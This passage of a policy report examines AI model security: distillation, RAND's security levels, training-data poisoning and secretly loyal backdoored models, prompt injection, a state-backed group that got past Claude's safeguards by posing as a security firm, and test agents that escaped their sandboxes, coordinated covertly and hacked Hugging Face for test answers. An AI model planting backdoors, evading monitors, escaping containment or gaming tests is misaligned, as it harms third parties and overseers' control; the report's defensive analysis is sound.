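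The US agencies recommend similar checks. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the warning signs, such as accounts that are active around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately, and sudden changes in the data that identify a user.

Detection has three weaknesses:

- **It often comes late.** MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges by the time Anthropic described its campaign, and a company that bans an account does not get the answers back.
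- **It can hit honest customers.** Suppose a company has 10 million accounts (an invented figure), of which 24,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches all of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag about 100,000 honest accounts, or four for every fraudulent one.
- **Some copying looks completely normal.** Tom's Hardware reports that foreign actors also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Nothing about such an account looks suspicious, because its owner was really using the model.

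Besides blocking an account, a company can make its answers less useful for training. The agencies suggest subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, limiting how deeply the model reasons for them, or secretly switching them to a weaker model. Secrecy matters because a distiller who knows about a ban will move to another account. But the agencies say the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when one fails. If a company mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, that customer gets worse answers without knowing why, which could matter a great deal to an engineer who relies on them.

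The agencies also recommend sharing information, which would help because distillers spread their requests over several providers. Anthropic saw only the traffic to Claude, so a campaign that looks small to Anthropic may be large in total. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted, but the agencies describe it as copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

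### How much ability a copy gains

None of these accounts measures how much the copying helped. To do that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the results, which outsiders can't do with a rival's model.

The strongest claims come from the accusers. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and the agencies say that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost. Neither gives a figure. The agencies fairly point out that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of obtaining data through distillation. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude come to perhaps 150 million tokens, and these seem unlikely to explain much of its success on their own.

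Kratsios makes the more modest claim that the copies match large American systems "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to The Decoder's summary. A student model learns most about the tasks its developer asked the original model about, so a copy can be excellent at coding tests and much weaker elsewhere. This fits the campaigns, which concentrated on a few commercially valuable abilities. Tom's Hardware describes DeepSeek's 2025 model and Kimi K3 as not quite as capable as the best American models, and says it is speculation that distillation played a role in their progress.

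A distiller also needs a good model to start with, and the computing power and staff to train it. Anthropic says that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. The answers can improve the starting model, but someone who has only the answers has no model to run.

### Is it pointless to guard the weights?

Sceptics conclude that RAND's higher levels waste money for any company with a public interface, since an attacker will choose the easier route of copying the model through its answers. The usual reply is that such a copy is incomplete, comes late and can be detected.

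The reply's strongest point is that the copy is only partial. Weights contain everything the model learned, including what its developer trained it to refuse to share. A distiller gets only the answers the model gives, including any he can trick it into giving. If the worry is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the weights are much more dangerous than a collection of coding answers. People with that aim are also unlikely to run a laboratory that can train large models.

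A terrorist group may not need to distill a model itself. Anthropic warns that models built by illicit distillation probably lack the original's safeguards, and that anyone can use them if the distiller publishes the weights. The group could then download a copy that a well-funded company has made. The danger depends on whether a copy that gains general skills, such as reasoning through a long technical problem, also gains dangerous abilities, and the reports on distillation campaigns don't establish whether it does.

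The claim that distillation produces a late copy has become less convincing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5 dates from June 2026 and the advisory from September, so Moonshot needed at most about three months. A distiller still has to wait for the model's release, whereas a thief can take the weights as soon as training ends.

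Calling this kind of copying "detectable" is only partly true, because the campaigns we know about are the ones that companies noticed. Still, a company is more likely to detect it than to detect a state stealing a file, since most advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years.

The value of guarding the weights depends on the attacker. A rival company that wants a good coding assistant can get much of what it wants from the model's answers, so a developer that spent hundreds of millions on SL4 would delay it only a little. An intelligence agency that wants a model's full abilities without safeguards, or a model that the developer has not released, still has to steal the weights. Companies probably want the highest levels mainly for such models, which are also the easiest to restrict access to, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A company that restricted access to every strong model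 would prevent most distillation, but it would also give up much of the income that pays for its security.

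## Tampering and hidden backdoors

An attacker can alter a model without stealing its weights or distilling its answers, both of which leave the developer's copy unchanged. RAND's levels grade protection against theft and copying, so they don't cover tampering.

An intruder could use an engineer's login to add a few hundred documents to the training data for a company's next model. Limits on outgoing data would not stop her, because she would not be copying the weights. If the company trained the model on her documents and then guarded the finished weights at SL4, it could truthfully say that most intelligence agencies would probably fail to steal the model, but it would be selling a product with a hidden behaviour that she chose.

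### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Protecting a model's integrity means ensuring that nobody makes secret or unauthorised changes to its weights, its training data or the systems that train it, as the LessWrong post *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* explains. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because the model does worse on tests. Subversion can take several forms:

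- A model may be biased on every topic, for example in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find this by asking enough political questions.
- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write insecure code only when it recognises a US government project.
- A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves someone's interests across many situations and doesn't need a particular trigger.

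*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses the term "principal" for the person or organisation that a secretly loyal model serves. The principal could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model.

Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme for anybody. The position paper reports that people can already train secret loyalties into open models in ways that tests of the models' answers don't reveal. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the position paper's definition of secret loyalty requires only that a model's outputs or actions advance the principal's interests and that nobody discloses this. The paper also mentions a leading model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering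 some politically sensitive questions. A developer evidently released the model with this habit, though that doesn't prove anyone planted it.

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that loyalty is hard to apply to language models because they lack the continuity of a person. Defining loyalty by what the model does avoids this problem.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, classifies these cases by the range of situations in which a model acts for its principal and the range of things it might do. A simple backdoor has one trigger and one fixed response. An auditor looking for a broader loyalty has no particular phrase or action to search for, although a model that acts on its loyalty more often gives the auditor more chances to detect it.

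The worst case in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough note, is a secretly loyal AI that helps its principal seize power. Such systems might do AI research and tamper with the training of their successors to pass on the loyalty.

### Who would tamper, and how

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, because they have strong motives and have sabotaged industrial systems before. They think insiders are moderately likely to attempt tampering, including executives, who can often override security controls. They also worry about AI agents with goals of their own, and about terrorist groups, which they expect to manage only crude attacks. They do not rank cybercriminals among the main threats, because tampering is less profitable than ransomware or stealing weights.

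RAND's attacker classes fit tampering poorly. OC3 is based largely on criminal syndicates, which have little reason to tamper. A chief executive would presumably count as an OC3 insider, but could overrule the people who run the SL3 measures meant to stop OC3 attackers.

In Banerjee and Aarne's account, an attacker typically gets into the company's systems through a network intrusion, stolen credentials or an insider, and then corrupts the model's development. RAND's measures can do a lot to prevent the break-in, but an attacker can skip that step by publishing poisoned text where the company will collect its training data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this to DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories.

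An outsider who plants poisoned text can't control whether it gets past the company's filters or affects the model as intended. An insider can study the filters first, and can also reach the smaller, mostly private datasets that companies use after the main training and may check less carefully. Or the insider can train a poisoned model separately and replace the real one with it.

Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of defence, all of which they consider underdeveloped:

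- securing the infrastructure, for example by requiring several people to approve changes to training data
- auditing the data, by filtering out poisoned content and recording where everything came from
- auditing the model, by testing its behaviour and examining its internal workings
- controlling the model after release, by assuming that it may be compromised, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can reach

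They also claim that no framework equivalent to RAND's maps threats to integrity, defines security levels or gives concrete guidance. This is fair for the scale as a whole but too strong for the top level. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists integrity as an objective alongside confidentiality, and includes the data that goes into a model among the assets to protect. Lisa Thiergart, one of its authors, says in *Security* that sabotage of training data and models has recently been discussed more and more. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also aims to protect integrity, but only for models that have finished training.

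### How few documents it takes

The best-known evidence on poisoned training data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by researchers at UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a very large model. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead.

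The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a trigger.

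A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If the number needed stays constant as models grow, poisoning gets easier, because a larger dataset gives attackers more places to put the same few documents.

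Souly and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour more complex than gibberish may need more poison, and that they did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their smaller experiments, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both limits. Their backdoor makes an AI agent issue an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put the models through clean further training. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request. The most effective version succeeded for 13 per cent of requests with the smallest model, 52 per cent with the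 middle one and 93 per cent with the largest. For the largest model, that implies an average chance of at least 8 per cent per attempt. With another kind of trigger, the largest model's success rate was only about 10 per cent.

These models are smaller than the largest ones Souly and colleagues trained, and much smaller than commercial models, so neither study shows what happens in frontier models. Hu and colleagues also used far more poison, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000 in the earlier study. However, they report that the attack still sometimes worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens.

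Further training can sometimes remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. The same kind of training had almost no effect on the backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested. This is probably because the first backdoor concerned refusals of harmful requests, which the clean data also covered, while the second was a hidden command that had little to do with the safety data. A company therefore can't rely on further training to remove a behaviour it doesn't know about.

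Filters would not fully prevent poisoning either. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to publish 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would be only about 0.0003 per cent of the training data for a model with 5 trillion parameters. At RAND's 2024 estimate of computing costs, generating that much text would cost less than $1,500. An OC2 attacker could afford that, but would still have to get the company to collect the text. The calculation assumes that 250 documents are enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than any in the study by Souly and colleagues.

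### Which measures against theft also help

Many measures against theft also make tampering harder, usually those that control who can reach a system rather than only what can leave it.

| Measure against theft | Does it help against tampering? | What a company would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Strict access control | Yes | Limits on who can change the weights, training data and filters, as well as who can read them |
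| Two-person approval | Yes | Approval for changing a dataset and for releasing a model |
| Insider threat programme | Yes | Checks that executives cannot override |
| Signed software and basic integrity checks | Yes | A way to check weights while training is still changing them |
| Supply-chain review | Yes | Review of the companies that supply data |
| Isolated network | Partly, by keeping intruders out | Screening of the data that the company brings in |
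| Secret encryption keys | Very little | Evidence that the model was sound before the company encrypted it |
| Limits on outgoing data | No | Controls on incoming data |

Limits on outgoing data work because model weights are enormous, but similar limits on incoming data would not keep out poisoned documents, which are tiny. The 250 documents total roughly 1.7 megabytes. They would get through in about four hours even if a company applied its tightest outgoing limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, to incoming data, and a real training run has to bring in terabytes.

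Encryption has a similar weakness, because encrypting a poisoned model only protects it from thieves. Keeping a company's signing keys secret does protect integrity, however, because anyone who steals a key used to sign models can make a swapped model look genuine.

Isolation doesn't stop a company from bringing in poisoned data itself. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore requires outside data to wait in a separate area until it has passed automated checks and human review. The standard acknowledges that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. People can't read enough of the data to make up for this. If 250 of 100 billion documents were poisoned and reviewers read a million chosen at random, they would have a 0.25 per cent chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

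Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep the filters confidential and to divide the work on them between teams, because an attacker who knows how the filters work can write text that passes them. RAND's insight levels may therefore help protect integrity too. However, Banerjee and Aarne admit that dividing the work reduces productivity and could make the filters worse.

### Why tampering is harder to detect than theft

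Stealing a model requires moving a very large file, which guards and software can watch for, but a poisoned training document arrives through the company's normal data collection along with billions of harmless ones.

Ordinary tests probably won't reveal a backdoor to a tester who doesn't know its trigger. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models scored 58.5 per cent on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned model. The poisoned models also did not issue the hidden command in a standard test of ordinary command-line requests.

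Examining a model's internal workings is more promising than testing its behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne say it can often find backdoors that such tests miss, but that attackers could design backdoors to evade it. Checking the training data can also fail. They cite an experiment in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

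Nobody can recall stolen weights, but a company still has its tampered model and can re-examine it as methods improve, then withdraw or retrain it. This can't undo the harm already done. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company that discovers a backdoor in its coding agent after nine months, when the agent has written nearly all the country's new software and nobody can tell which parts are safe.

### Certifying a model as untampered

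A company can easily check that a finished model hasn't changed. It computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does, and signs it. It can then compare the running model's fingerprint with the signed one, which would catch someone who swapped the weights after training. During training, though, the weights change at every step, so the company has no fixed fingerprint to compare them with.

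Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording each training step, including the weights before and after, the data and the random numbers. They expect this to create major storage problems. For a hypothetical 1-terabyte model trained in 100,000 steps, saving one copy of the weights per step would take 100,000 terabytes.

They also want research on making training exactly repeatable, so that an independent auditor could repeat it and compare the results. Repeating a whole training run would cost about as much as the original, so an auditor would probably repeat only a sample. If someone had tampered with one of 1,000 segments and the auditor repeated 100 at random, the auditor would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the tampering.

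Even a perfect record would show only that the approved data and code produced this model, not that the data was free of poison. To gain more confidence, the company could plant known malicious samples to see whether its filters catch them, and let outside experts try to poison a copy of its training system. Banerjee and Aarne recommend separate teams for breaking into the network and for attacking the model, since few people are good at both. They don't know how to test defences against poisoned pre-training data realistically, because the backdoor has to survive the whole development process before anyone can tell whether the attack worked.

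In an honest certificate, the auditors would therefore have to list their checks and report that they found no tampering, but they could not promise that the model has no backdoor.

### One scale, two scales or a profile

RAND can fairly reply that its 2024 report called integrity important but left it out of scope. The report left out training data partly because developers often collect it from public sources or buy it, so they don't have exclusive control over it. This is a good reason not to spend much on keeping the data secret, but the same lack of control makes it possible to poison the data.

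The levels have since taken on a broader meaning. In his 2025 proposal for reaching SL5, Nevo wrote about securing AI against theft, "malicious modification, and sabotage", and wanted interfaces that prevent any one person from changing the weights alone. Someone who reads only this proposal might assume that the 2024 lists were designed to stop tampering.

Banerjee and Aarne would add integrity to a single standard, with protections for SL3, SL4 and SL5 matched to RAND's attackers. Companies would then have one set of instructions, which makes sense because many of the measures overlap. But RAND's ranking of attackers doesn't work well for tampering. An amateur can publish poisoned text, and the defences against it are among the least developed, so a hard, unsolved requirement might belong at SL1, which is supposed to be the easy level. Banerjee and Aarne avoid this problem by starting at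 SL3.

A separate integrity scale could rank attackers by access instead of budget. It might run from outsiders who can only publish text, through people who can change the company's data, to executives who can overrule the checks. RAND set a precedent for a second scale with its insight levels. But people already confuse the existing scales, and a third would make this worse.

A profile that reports weights, insights and integrity separately is probably the best choice. The argument for one standard is that it gives companies a single set of instructions, but a company can follow one standard and still report several results. The integrity entry doesn't need to be a number yet, because nobody has good evidence about which measures stop which attackers. Instead, the company could report that the running model matches the signed one, that auditors repeated a tenth of the training run, and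 that it filtered its public data but can't rule out poisoned data.

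## Securing models in use: applications and agents

A model that nobody has stolen or altered can still do harm once people start using it. A customer can ask it for help with a crime, a stranger can plant instructions in a document it reads, and a model that controls a computer can reach other people's systems. RAND's security levels for model weights don't grade protection against these harms unless they also help someone gain access to the weights.

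### Five places where a model runs

RAND considered five environments in which a company has to protect its model. The examples in the last two columns are not RAND's.

| Environment | A theft that the levels cover | A harm that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Training | An intruder copies a half-trained model | A model in training finds a way onto the internet |
| Research on trained models | A researcher walks off with a spare copy | A model under test attacks another company |
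| Internal use by the developer's staff | An employee abuses a tool that can read the weights | A coding assistant leaks a colleague's files |
| Public interface, sometimes with further training on customers' own data | A customer works out some of the weights from the answers | A customer uses the model for fraud |
| On-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model | A thief copies the file from the customer's machines | The customer misuses the model and the developer never sees the requests |

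RAND considers each environment only as a route by which the weights could get out. For example, at SL3 it suggests that customers of the public interface send only text and receive only the model's output. This makes the weights hard to copy, but it does not stop the model from giving a customer instructions for hacking a bank.

The gap between protecting weights and preventing misuse is widest in on-premises deployment. When the model runs on a customer's machines, the developer can't watch for abuse or close accounts. The customer could protect the weights at SL4 while misusing the model for years. RAND's SL3 list also rules out access to the weights for any "third-party service", which is hard to reconcile with on-premises deployment unless a customer doesn't count as a service.

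Some measures against theft probably reduce misuse too. At SL2, a company trains its model on examples of known attacks and adds private text before each customer's request, which limits the customer's control over the answer. At SL3, it looks for hostile inputs and blocks malicious queries, and at SL4 it also checks the outputs. A company could use these tools to look for fraud or hacking, but it can meet the level without looking for fraud.

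### Instructions hidden in the input

A language model receives everything as text, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email it reads, and it can't reliably tell which parts are commands. Prompt injection takes advantage of this. Someone who knows you use an AI assistant for your email could send you a message that tells the assistant to forward your other messages to him.

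RAND counts prompt injection as an attack vector only when it leads to running code. One of its examples is MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' questions into short programs. An attacker wrote a question that made the model produce a program of his choosing, which gave him access to settings the application was supposed to keep private. Such an attack could be a step towards a model's weights. Forwarded emails usually don't help an attacker reach the weights, so the email attack is outside RAND's scope even though it exploits the same weakness.

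This boundary is becoming harder to draw. RAND notes that manipulating a model could help a thief steal weights if the company uses that model for security, for example to recognise hostile network traffic. As companies give models more security work, successful prompt injections will more often weaken the protection of the weights too.

The damage also grows when the model is an agent, meaning that software carries out the actions it chooses, such as opening a web page or running a command. The software returns each result to the model, which then chooses the next action until the task is finished. A hidden instruction that makes a chatbot give a bad answer may make an agent delete files or spend money. How much harm an agent can do depends mostly on what its owner has connected it to, which a security level for the model's weights doesn't describe.

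### Spies who didn't need to steal the model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company first noticed in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the case in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*.

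That percentage is Anthropic's estimate, and outsiders can't check it without the company's records. If it is right, each person in the group did five to ten times as much work as they could have alone.

At SL3, Anthropic would limit how fast each account receives answers, but this would probably not have prevented the campaign. At RAND's example rate of 100 tokens per second, one account can still receive 8.6 million tokens a day, or nearly 290,000 for each of the 30 targets. The limit is meant to slow the theft of a terabyte of data, and a hacking campaign needs far less text than that.

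SL5 would not have helped either, because its isolated network doesn't apply to weights in production use, and the group was using the production model. So a company could stop the top-priority operations of the strongest states and still unknowingly sell those states access to its model.

The case also shows why weight security matters. Anthropic could detect and disrupt the campaign because Claude was running on a service it controlled. If the group had stolen the weights, it would not have needed a cover story, and Anthropic would have had no suspicious activity to notice. Weight security doesn't prevent misuse, but the developer's other defences against misuse depend on it.

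Misuse is also not rare. A catalogue of hacking groups files Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report under 37 group labels, though the labels don't show how serious each case was.

### Agents that attacked another company

In the second kind of case, nobody outside the developer does anything wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

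OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, looking for material that would help them pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The attack did not improve their scores.

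OpenAI had several chances to notice:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about the same test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** Investigators found that someone had taken over a service that the agents used. OpenAI took it offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
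- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. By then, agents also had administrator access to one of its own research clusters.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the activity with the break-in at Hugging Face.

Three outside researchers also examined the incident, working for six days on OpenAI's premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt's summary says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unapproved message board, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages. However, OpenAI had asked for the investigation and limited it to events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its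 agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Information about the missed warnings in May and June, and about what the agents did inside OpenAI's network after 13 July, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

### What a higher level would have changed

RAND's levels cover how well a developer protects its weights from other people. In this case, OpenAI's model was itself the threat to others, and OpenAI does not report that anyone took weights. Hugging Face would have learned little about its own risk by checking OpenAI's security level beforehand.

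SL3 might still have helped. Its strictest measures apply to the machines that hold the weights, and an agent's sandbox is normally a different machine. But SL3 also requires constant monitoring for unusual activity and two independent layers of security. OpenAI's technical report draws a lesson close to RAND's rule, that controls must be independent of one another. A company that applied these measures to its whole research network, and acted on the alerts, would have had a good chance of stopping the agents in June.

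Another item on the SL3 list is more ambiguous. RAND says that developers of sufficiently capable models should not offer a separate interface that avoids the usual limits and monitoring, probably to protect the weights. OpenAI, though, had deliberately switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do without them, and it was not running its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this claim may be too favourable because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident.

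SL5 would probably have prevented the attack. A model under test is not in production use, so the company would keep it on the isolated network. But the sandboxes would have to be on that network too, because if the model's output can reach a sandbox outside, the model can control a computer there.

Isolation is also often incomplete in practice. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks meant to be isolated had about 300 unintended communication events a year. An accidental connection is fairly harmless if nobody is waiting to use it, but hundreds of agents that keep looking for a way out are much more likely to find it.

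Axios reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI also blames the models' behaviour, such as persisting with impossible tasks and readily adopting other agents' goals. It later found in tests that giving the models the instructions and software its customers get could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

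That is a large improvement, but the number of agents matters. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1 per cent chance of trying to break out (an invented figure), at least one almost certainly would. If the chance fell a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent, there would still be an 11 per cent chance of at least one attempt. One agent can be enough, because these agents told each other what they had found.

### What isolation costs

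Cutting agents off from the outside world would reduce the risk, but it would also remove much of what makes them useful. An agent that writes software has to install other people's software, and one that books a trip has to use websites. OpenAI says in its technical report that its controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Its sandboxes were not completely closed because some tasks needed web browsing or software packages.

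In 2024, RAND thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and it wanted more research before companies tried to serve customers at SL5. In August 2026, RAND described secure data centres for inference (running a finished model to get answers) that would meet SL5, and said that companies could build them now with proven technology.

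The design divides the facility into separate zones and depends on three restrictions:

- **One-way links.** A data diode is a piece of hardware that carries data in one direction only. Someone who takes over the computer at the receiving end can't send anything back through it.
- **Formally verified parts.** Engineers prove mathematically that the rules for moving data between zones work as specified. A proof covers only what is in the specification, so it can show that a link accepts nothing but text without showing that the text is harmless.
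- **Few features and fixed software.** Simple components are easier to prove correct. But any change to a verified component means checking the proof again, so the operator can't keep adding features as a commercial service does.

RAND acknowledges that these restrictions, along with limited connectivity and physical access, narrow the range of uses. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also advises starting with detailed design and prototypes, so "can be built today" is a judgement about the technology and does not mean that such a facility already exists.

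The narrow range of uses also helps make the protection strong. Suppose an emergency service asks such a model 10,000 questions a day and gets answers of 1,000 tokens each, or about 40 megabytes a day in total. If the facility lets out no more than that, copying a 1-terabyte model would take 68 years, compared with ten days in Rinberg's example of a commercial service. Even with sixteenfold compression, it would take more than four years.

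Such a facility would have kept out the spies of 2025, because it would not have served the general public. It would also have contained OpenAI's agents, but they could not have done tasks that required the internet. Documents with hidden instructions could still come in, so prompt injection would remain possible, but a model that can't send messages or change anything outside the facility could do little more than give a wrong answer. An authorised user could still ask for something harmful.

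Most companies couldn't stay in business if they kept all their models in isolated facilities. A developer might isolate only its most dangerous model and offer the others online, but then the models with the most outside users would have the least isolation.

### Who covers the deployed model

Developers have separate safeguards for models that customers use. OpenAI's include standing instructions to the model, classifiers that look for dangerous requests, and a system that reviews agents' actions. Anthropic's ASL-3 had both a Security Standard against theft and a Deployment Standard against misuse through the company's own service.

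The ASL standards set stricter requirements for more capable models, whereas RAND's levels are graded by who is attacking. A company could therefore need strong deployment safeguards for a model that few states would bother to steal, such as one that is unusually good at writing fraudulent emails.

Neither kind of protection covered the Hugging Face incident. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it did not get the safeguards for released models. Measures against weight theft weren't aimed at it either, because its agents were trying to get the test answers, not weights.

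OpenAI has since introduced rules that partly fill this gap, and these are also graded. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company must monitor the written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. For models in the class of its newer Astra, it must do so whenever they use tools. After one of the most severe alerts, the team must pause the activity unless it can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could check this rule, and it is much stricter than the practice in June, when the test continued after an alert. But the rule applies to only one company and covers only the monitoring of agents.

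Public guidance is less specific about agents. In July, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and security gaps in data centres that train and run models and offers basic recommendations. These should help protect the machines that agents run on, but they do not grade how well a company controls the agents. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* does not yet include measures specific to a misbehaving model.

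A graded scale for agents would be hard to build with RAND's method, because RAND's experts could draw on decades of experience with spies and criminals, and nobody has comparable experience with agents. For now, a company would tell readers more by stating what its agents can reach, whether its safeguards also run during internal tests, and how long it takes to notice an agent that has left its sandbox than by giving a grade. OpenAI took 11 days to detect its agents' activity after they regained access to the internet on 8 July.

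### Do users know what the levels leave out?

RAND can reply that its scale was never meant to cover deployed models, and that its 2024 report explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate access. The scale isn't flawed for omitting a problem it never claimed to address. Adding misuse to the levels would also make them less clear, because a company would have to meet two unrelated goals to reach a single level.

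Specialists seem to understand that a scale for guarding weights belongs with data-centre security. At a workshop on the security of AI data centres, NIST (2026) put talks on RAND's SL3 and on SL5 in a session about data-centre security and its standards. The companies' policies also separate theft from misuse, as Anthropic's two standards did.

Customers could easily misread the levels, because RAND defines each one as "a system" that can likely thwart certain attackers, and a customer would naturally take "the system" to be the product he uses. SL4, for example, means only that intelligence agencies would probably fail to steal the model. If a hospital buys an assistant from a company at SL4, its managers might wrongly conclude that these agencies can't get at patients' records through the assistant. One email with hidden instructions could still cause the assistant to leak them.

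RAND's own wording sometimes obscures the scope of its levels for weights. The newer names WSL1 to WSL5 make that scope much clearer. But two weeks after introducing them, RAND warned in the summary of its data-centre proposal of "theft, manipulation, and misuse" by sophisticated adversaries and offered "Security Level 5 facilities" as protection. A hurried reader would take this to mean that SL5 also prevents misuse.

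## Shared vocabulary, planning target or certificate

The harm from misreading a security level depends on what people use the level for. If a security engineer tells a colleague that a lab is "roughly SL3" and the colleague pictures something slightly different, one more question clears up the misunderstanding. If a company misreads a level and builds a data centre to the wrong specification, it may lose years. If a government allows a company to train a dangerous model because the company holds an SL4 certificate, a mistake in the certificate could let a foreign state obtain the model. RAND designed its scale mainly as a shared vocabulary, partly as a planning target and not at all for certification.

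### Talking about security

RAND wrote in 2024 that companies and policymakers need "a shared understanding" of how security measures translate into actual security. A vocabulary doesn't have to be exact to help with this. The estimates that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 told the public something, although nobody had agreed on how to measure it. But people do have to mean the same thing by the same number, and there are already two ways to go wrong:

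- **Factories have security levels too.** ISA/IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, has its own SL1 to SL4, which also rise with the strength of the attacker. An engineer who moves from a power company to an AI lab could easily assume that SL3 means the same in both places.
- **SL5 has two meanings.** RAND's SL5 concerns the theft of weights. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also covers AI research, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out, and it aims to keep all of these intact and available as well as secret. A company could therefore reach RAND's SL5 and still fall short of the draft's.

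RAND calls its lists of security measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It adds that the levels don't by themselves imply how much security anyone should have, so a legislature that wrote "SL3" into law would have to justify that choice itself.

### Deciding what to start early

A planning target has to show which work can't wait. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But it says a company that has to climb several levels within a few years may need to start the slowest higher-level measures immediately. RAND groups its measures by level, not by how long they take, so a company has to work out for itself which ones are slow.

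The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is trying to do this for the top level. It brings together staff from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. It wants AI labs to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

In March 2026, Lisa Thiergart and five colleagues at the Task Force published the first draft of the *SL5 Standard*. It covers only requirements that companies have to plan years ahead if they want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029:

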